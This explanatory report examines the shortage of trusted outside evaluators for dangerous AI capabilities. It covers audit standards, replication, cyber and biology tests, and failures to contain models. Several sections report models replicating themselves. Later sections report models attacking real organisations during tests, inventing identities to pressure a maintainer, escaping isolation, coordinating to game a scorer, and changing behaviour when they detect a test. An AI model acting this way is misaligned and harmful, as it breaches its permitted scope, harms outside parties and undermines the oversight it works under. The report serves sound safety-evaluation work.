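# The shortage of trusted external evaluators for dangerous AI capabilities

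## What would be certified, and who tests models today

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that develop the most capable AI models test new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also check whether it could obtain computing power, run copies of itself there and keep them running without human help, which researchers call autonomous replication. The developer usually publishes some of the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies the model, and decides for itself whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess what the model can do and then assess the safeguards meant to prevent harm, and outsiders can complement either stage.

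No outside organisation certifies AI models, though some do test them, and by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let some of these testers work inside the company. A certificate would be a signed statement by an outside body that a named model meets a stated standard, so that a buyer, an insurer or a government could rely on it without repeating the tests. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years on policy at OpenAI, makes a comparison with vacuum cleaners, whose buyers can count on an independent laboratory having tested the battery against a safety standard (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Buyers of AI models have no such assurance, and in September 2026 companies and officials in Washington had still not decided whom to trust to provide it (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

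### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Press reports tend to call any outside tester an auditor, but little of an auditing system exists beyond evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower. The evaluator gives the model tasks that resemble steps towards serious harm, tries to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation), and scores the result. The aim is to learn what the model can do, whether or not it tends to do it.

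Developers' reports often mention "red-teaming" alongside evaluations, but the two take quite different amounts of work. A red-teamer is typically a specialist, in biology for example, who spends perhaps ten hours trying to get harmful output from the model by any method they can think of. An evaluation suite can take a team thousands of hours to build, and the team can then run it in much the same way on one model after another. Both show how a model behaves when tested, but people still have to decide what score is too high.

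An auditor checks a developer's claims, and the practices behind them, against a stated standard, using non-public information such as internal documents, training records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want such audits to become routine, but say that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. They count a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, likewise found that no standard settles what a rigorous audit involves.

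Some developers already write risk reports, documents that argue from evidence that the risk from their models is acceptably low, and the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has reviewed several of Anthropic's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns a February 2026 report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Almost no outsider had such inside evidence a few years earlier. But Anthropic supplied this evidence, and METR's reviewers had conceded about an earlier pilot that their practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

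Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far an audit can be relied on. At level 1, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They call this level the peak of current practice and place METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk there. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now, so an outside body that issued a certificate in 2026 would be taking the developer's word for some of what it certified.

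The simplest certificate would state that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as keep copies of itself running or give a would-be poisoner useful help, even with good tools and skilled people assisting it. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the evaluator has to certify instead that safeguards keep the capability from causing harm. These safeguards include refusals, filters, monitoring and containment, and several of them are part of the developer's servers and procedures rather than the model. Brundage and colleagues warn of what they call an abstraction error, in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model that passes its tests could still do damage through a badly guarded internal system.

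Developers also keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they would attach explicit conditions to every finding and have it lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Public release may also be the wrong time to certify a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as writing, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." If he is right, a certificate issued just before release comes too late for some of the risk.

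Accreditation means that a government or standards body recognises an evaluator as fit to issue certificates. No such scheme exists for dangerous AI capabilities, though Brundage and colleagues propose one. Governments have so far produced only guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, and AISI (2026), the British member institute, presents it as support for the growing group of third-party evaluators. Evaluators have also begun to set terms for themselves. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" that, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, includes questions about the conditions of each evaluation and about conflicts of interest. Following either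 document improves an evaluator's practices but does not give it official standing.

### The present evaluators

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom lobbies for legislation on outside checks, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Far fewer get access to models before public release.

METR is the evaluator most often mentioned in connection with autonomy. It estimates how long a task a model can complete, reviews risk reports, and supplied two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It has also agreed to run two assessments at OpenAI, one of alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) and one of monitoring. Both centre on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Apollo Research looks for models that might covertly work against their developers and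 examines whether existing safeguards would catch them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It also studies how tests can mislead. In August 2026 its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the apparent identity of the user. Krywko reports that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but it is a concern for outside evaluators who want to know how a model treats strangers.

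SecureBio, also a nonprofit, covers biology. It tested OpenAI's Astra model before release and has been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. None of these groups covers the full range of serious harm. A certificate covering that range would need several of them, or a new body that hired from all of them.

Commercial firms do similar work under contract. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity and published an evaluation of GPT-5's hacking abilities with OpenAI in August 2025. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is to carry out model evaluations and adversarial testing at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. OpenAI's *Our first phase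 of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire as an assessor beside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but ITPro notes that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. The work is useful engineering help, but it is far from a verdict that outsiders could rely on. Larger contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems, mostly for clients who want to know whether a product suits them.

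The remaining evaluators are state institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety problems, which developers then fixed. In a few government collaborations, evaluators have seen more than an ordinary user would, including models' written reasoning and internal documents. These two institutes come closer to public authority than any other current evaluator, but they report findings and do not declare a model fit for release. A developer could still release a model despite unfavorable findings.

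The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is often named alongside the evaluators but does no testing. Brundage launched it in January 2026, and it works on standards for audits and on policies that would encourage them. "We're a think tank," he told Kahn, adding that AVERI had no interest in conducting audits itself. He expects accounting, assurance and testing firms to take on that work, or start-ups to form to do it.

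### From the GPT-4 test to the reviews of 2026

Outside testing for autonomous replication goes back to early 2023, when OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, examine GPT-4 before launch. ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and spread on its own. OpenAI gave the team several early versions but no ability to fine-tune them (train them further on the task), and never provided the version it released. The released version could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses of this kind had been among the things limiting the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

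ARC did comparable work on Anthropic's Claude, and many people came to believe that an independent body was now auditing the leading developers. METR later published a correction saying that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally expected the results to inform the decision to release. METR also said that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and that its first priority was the science of evaluation, which did not require it to be an auditor. A staff member said the correction was partly meant to keep the public from believing that METR had oversight of all the developers and would raise the alarm if it saw something bad.

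A survey of developers' public statements in 2024 found very few cases over about a year, even after a correction, in which developers gave outside groups special access to unreleased models. It found no sign that METR had received such access since the first half of 2023. The one recent case it first identified was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing of a model with AISI. The correction added Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which Google had given outside groups several weeks with a pre-release version and let them turn down the safety filters.

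People close to the matter disagreed about what limited outside testing, and the remedy depends partly on who was right. The METR staff member said that developers' reluctance to share access and information was a greater limit than METR's own capacity or expertise. An Anthropic employee, responding to demands for a stronger commitment, said he knew of no third party able to perform a real audit and cited METR's disclaimer as support. Each had a point, but the disclaimer is weak support for the Anthropic employee's position. METR had named restricted access as one reason for the disclaimer, and an evaluator can hardly show that it is able to audit a developer that has not given it access.

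Developers have since made more use of outside evaluators, though unevenly. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports within a year, and system cards now regularly cite outside tests. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators still received only the access that any user has, under confidential contracts, and that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers.

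### What would make an evaluator trustworthy

Developers have their own views of what an outside evaluator needs, and Anthropic's has changed. In a 2023 comment to a US government agency, Anthropic asked for auditors who were technically literate, security-conscious and flexible, meaning able to do robust but lightweight assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a different list, which begins with expertise and independence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) reports the other two items as sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Neither independence nor publication was among the three qualities listed in 2023. These four conditions are a reasonable start, though a company should not decide alone what makes a good evaluator. METR's account of what was missing in 2023 suggests a fifth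 condition, that the findings have consequences.

Besides running tests, a competent evaluator has to contain a dangerous model during testing and judge how far the results apply beyond the test. It also has to notice when a result is misleading, for example because the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure results are informative outside the test settings. Better hiring will not fully solve that problem, because part of the difficulty is the state of the science.

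Access also limits what even an excellent evaluator can conclude. A team that can only send questions to a finished product cannot say much about how the developer trained it, or about a more capable version the company uses internally. Anthropic describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands.

Evaluators need the freedom to publish because people can't judge a certificate without seeing the evidence for it. Developers have secrets worth protecting, including some that would be dangerous if misused. But they also have an interest in limiting what evaluators disclose. Reuters reported in October 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

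Existing evaluators are criticized most over their independence. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the companies they would police. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed, in a report quoted by NPR, that needing access to unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay cordial with those companies. Mother Jones (2026), in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the individual members of the teams assessing it. Even an evaluator that acted with integrity under such terms might fail to convince people who were not already inclined to trust it.

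Consequences have so far depended on the developer's goodwill. When AISI and CAISI found problems, the companies chose to fix them. NPR found no law that required outside evaluation, and six technology companies signed only a voluntary pledge at the White House in September 2026 to use an independent auditor or evaluator. Brundage told Kahn that pressure could also come from corporate customers, insurers and investors who refuse to deal with an unaudited developer. Evaluators would need to face consequences too. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

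## Testing for autonomous replication and serious harm

Evaluators cannot responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads, so they test for autonomous replication in simulated settings. Most tests cover only one part of the process. AISI, the British institute, uses RepliBench, a benchmark with twenty families of tasks. RepliBench divides replication into the abilities a model would need: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a copy of itself, starting that copy on another machine, and keeping it running.

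### The stages of replication

A copy of a large model needs a powerful computer, which somebody usually has to pay for. AISI's tasks for this stage include passing financial services' identity checks for new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In such a test, the evaluator sets up an imitation of the service and records whether the model obtains a usable account or machine.

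To replicate, a model mainly needs to copy its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers, so those models would have to get their weights out. An evaluator can test this by putting a file of weights in a mock company network and seeing whether the model can get it out. This step is hardly needed for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agent could also spread without copying its weights, by copying only the program that directs the model and continuing to call the model over the internet, but the developer could stop those copies by closing the account.

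Next, the model has to install the right software on the new machine, load the weights and get the copy to respond. This is the easiest stage to score, because the evaluator can send the copy a question and see whether it answers. Persistence is harder to score because it depends on what the copy has to survive, which could be a restart of the machine in a simple test or an administrator looking for it in a demanding one. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, grades models by levels of replication and persistence.

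AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of the 20 RepliBench task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to start copies on new machines and keep access to them. AISI cautions that its tasks are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It thought models at the time were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

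The 60% is an average over separate tasks, so it is not the chance that a model would complete the whole process. If the four stages counted equally, a model that scored 80% on three of them and zero on the fourth would also average 60%, but it would never replicate.

METR has assessed the same threat less directly. In 2024 it described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to rogue replication, and it later reached the same conclusion about a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It based the later conclusion partly on an estimate that the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

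A general measure like this does not require the evaluator to anticipate every step a replicating model might take. But the conclusion soon becomes outdated. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, METR's results imply that the length of software task models can handle has doubled about every four months since late 2024. A finding about the near successors of GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The finding also relied partly on OpenAI's own statements. METR (2025) reported that the company's answers to an "assurance checklist" had increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

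### Replication from end to end

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combined several of the stages. The team, from the research group Palisade, told agents, which are models equipped with a program that lets them operate a computer, to break into a specified server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

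The table gives the main results of Air and colleagues, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
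| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The researchers tracked each run through eight milestones, which show where the older models failed. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs and started the software that runs the copy in 26, but only 6 of the copies worked. This fits AISI's 2025 finding that models were weakest at setting up copies. Opus 4.6 had largely overcome that weakness a few months later.

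Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of what a model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. But an ordinary user would see lower rates than those in the table. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the larger Qwen model in 77 of 124. However, Air and colleagues found the Qwen models' refusals inconsistent, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

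The researchers also checked whether copies could make further copies. In a single demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. When the team repeated the later steps many times in the laboratory with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% for the second copy in the chain and 6% for the third.

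The targets were easy. Each had one deliberate weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, and the login details the agent needed were stored where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. The agents also did not have to earn money, take guarded weights from a developer or keep a copy running while someone tried to remove it. However, the team did not train any model for the task or tune the supporting software to it, and either step might have raised the rates.

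Results depend heavily on where a tester draws the boundaries of the task. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a much older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, replicated in 70% of attempts, but the agent already had access to the target machine. A certificate that gave only a "replication rate" would be of little use to a reader unless it also listed which stages the evaluator tested and which it supplied.

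An evaluator could no longer certify that the open-weight models in the table are unable to copy themselves onto a poorly defended server. It is still unknown whether any model could survive outside a test environment. The closed models in the trial are no longer the strongest available, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

Developers now give less weight to replication. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first required stricter safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that the 2026 version drops replication from the thresholds for those safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it into a research category that no longer delays a release. An outside evaluator therefore cannot assume that the developer has tested for replication thoroughly, or that a worrying result would delay a release.

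### Chained stages and repeated attempts

Suppose, for illustration, that a model must complete four stages to replicate itself, and that it has a 60% chance of success at each, regardless of how the earlier stages went. It would then complete all four in about 13% of its attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But if it made ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, so the chance of at least one working copy would be about 75%.

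An agent that notices a failure can also retry only the stage that failed, which is less wasteful than starting again from the beginning. With two tries at each stage, the success rate per stage rises from 60% to 84%, and the rate for the whole chain rises from 13% to about 50%.

Working copies can then make attempts of their own. In the same example, a copy that made ten attempts before somebody shut it down would leave 1.3 new copies on average, so the number of copies would tend to grow. A copy that made only seven would leave 0.9 on average, and the copies would tend to die out. Whether copies spread at a 13% success rate therefore depends on how long each one survives, which the Palisade trial did not cover.

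Real attempts may not be independent. A model that fails because a file transfer timed out may well succeed on another attempt, but retrying can be useless if the model lacks a necessary skill or if every provider makes the same identity check. In the Palisade trial, failures after copying began were mostly of the kind that retrying can overcome. Air and colleagues attributed them to timeouts and to agents running out of working memory for text, rather than to limits of ability.

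Retries were also cheap. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and hardware able to run the smaller Qwen models rented for $1 to $2 an hour. In the real world, a failed attempt may also alert a defender, which simulations usually omit. Still, a low success rate per run is not reassuring by itself if an attacker or a model can retry cheaply. Evaluators should state how many attempts they allowed and what each one cost.

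### Cyberattack

A model that cannot replicate might still help criminals break into a company, so evaluators have to test its cyberattack abilities separately. The simplest tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI has 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

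These exercises isolate particular skills, while a real attacker has to combine many of them over hours or days. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. The range it reports on most, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model begins with a foothold inside the network and has to work through 32 steps to take sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range.

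AISI ran the strongest models ten times each and averaged the results. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which are the usual measure of how much work it does. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 runs, and the technology site The Decoder shows it also averaging around 22 steps. AISI later raised GPT-5.5's count of finished runs to 3.

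AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 for the earlier version. Chance alone could explain that rise, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that later versions of a single model can differ meaningfully in capability, so an evaluator would need to certify a particular version rather than a product name.

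The results depend heavily on how much computing the evaluator pays for. Models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that they would have gone further with more. A full run on the range costs only roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, though DeepSeek's model made much less progress than the leaders. At a success rate of 3 in 10, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one success.

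The range has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, so it does not show whether a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI also expects undefended ranges to become too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and is developing new ones with monitoring and live responses to intrusions.

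Assessments of newer models have moved closer to real conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. The security firm Irregular also judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both statements can be true because "well-protected" and "fully hardened" are different standards, and most organisations fall short of both. Nobody could now certify that Astra is unable to help with a serious cyberattack, so an evaluator would have to examine the safeguards around it.

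### Biology

Much of the difficulty in biology is manual work, which is hard to simulate on a computer. Written tests are quick and show large effects. In AISI's trends report, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments. Novices who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI then had some AI-written plans carried out in a laboratory to check its scoring. Even so, a feasible plan is of limited use to someone who lacks the manual skill to carry it out, such as the ability to keep cells free of contamination.

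*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

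The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and the true effect of AI could lie anywhere between cutting the success rate to about a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. People in the AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55% succeeded, just short of statistical significance). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. An analysis that the team devised afterwards,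 pooling all the tasks, estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though it could not rule out no effect. Taken together, the results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, and the main result does not prove otherwise.

The trial cannot show what current models would do, because participants began with Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and several generations of models have followed. In the Palisade trial, the replication rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6. That result does not establish a similar jump in biology, but it is a reason not to assume that nothing has changed.

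Users may have changed too. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although images can help diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More practised users, or beginners guided by software built for that purpose, might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

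The trial also removed obstacles that a real novice would face with or without AI. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one continuous project. The trial did not test how much AI might help a trained biologist.

Trials like this are too slow to run before every release. The participants finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, when the newest models in the study were about half a year old. An evaluator will have to rely mostly on written tests for a new model and use occasional laboratory trials to learn how far those tests overestimate or underestimate what people can do in practice.

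### What the tests demand of an evaluator

Replication tests need computing power to run copies of large models and software engineers who can build convincing imitations of banks, cloud providers and company networks. They also need people skilled at elicitation. When AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the program through which a model used its tools, the same model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. An evaluator without such staff could easily underestimate what a model can do.

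Cyber tests need experienced attackers to design the networks and, increasingly, defenders to protect them. Human experts also have to attempt the tasks, because otherwise evaluators can only guess how long each would take a specialist. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its narrower tasks and estimated the rest. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few of those have human timings. Security staff also have to guard the tests. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had acted outside the permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs.

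Biological capabilities are the most expensive to test. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory, 153 paid participants, biosafety training, an ethics board's approval, an independent statistician to assign the groups, and couriers to keep the assessors from learning who had used AI. The developers' Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. A small nonprofit could hardly fund a study like this every few months from its own budget.

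To decide whether a model's help matters, an evaluator has to know which steps stop people from making a weapon, and governments classify part of that knowledge, most obviously for nuclear weapons. The researchers in the novice trial used a harmless stand-in but still consulted national security experts about the risks of publishing. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for similar reasons. A private evaluator would need staff with security clearances or have to leave part of the assessment to a state institute.

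## Containing a model during dangerous tests

When evaluators test a model's hacking ability, they switch off its safety filters, which would hide what it can do. They give it tools and a target, and often repeat the exercise thousands of times. If someone has left a route from the test network to the internet, the model can attack real companies. In 2026 this happened at a commercial evaluator, a state institute and OpenAI.

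### The tests at Irregular

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest incident dated from April. All six runs used test environments built by the security firm Irregular. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises and were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open.

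In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of Irregular's fictional target. It extracted login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

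Anthropic (2026) reports that its first search also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found the set while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests at the same evaluator, Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's case to the environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. In a 4 August statement about incidents at two outside testing partners, OpenAI (2026) described a model that attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target.

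Irregular was at fault for the open connection and for a background check that failed to find the real company. But Anthropic had not verified the isolation either. Its prompt misdescribed the environment and didn't limit where the model could look for the flag, and neither company monitored the runs as they happened. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the companies, which suggests that neither was clearly responsible for checking it.

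Anthropic is also responsible for how its models behaved. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An evaluator can't correct such tendencies in someone else's model, so it has to plan for them.

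Such incidents are also easy to miss. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Anthropic had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the tests were over.

### The UK institute's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in late July, using seven models with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single one of its 35 runs.

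In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than technical barriers.

The ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's model reused a credential that the other developer's agent had left in the open. An evaluator running many agents at once therefore has to isolate them from each other as well as from the outside world.

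Most of the errors in the set-up were AISI's. OpenAI confirms that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The developers are also at fault because their models attacked or misused outside services without being told to, and in Anthropic's case tried to deceive real people.

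The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring was slow and didn't detect it until 28 July. AISI responded well after the alert. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

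OpenAI itself, not an outside evaluator, was running the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking tasks, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. The agents got past both restrictions by using previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems, even though OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand. Irregular, by contrast, could have prevented its incidents by closing a connection.

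Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

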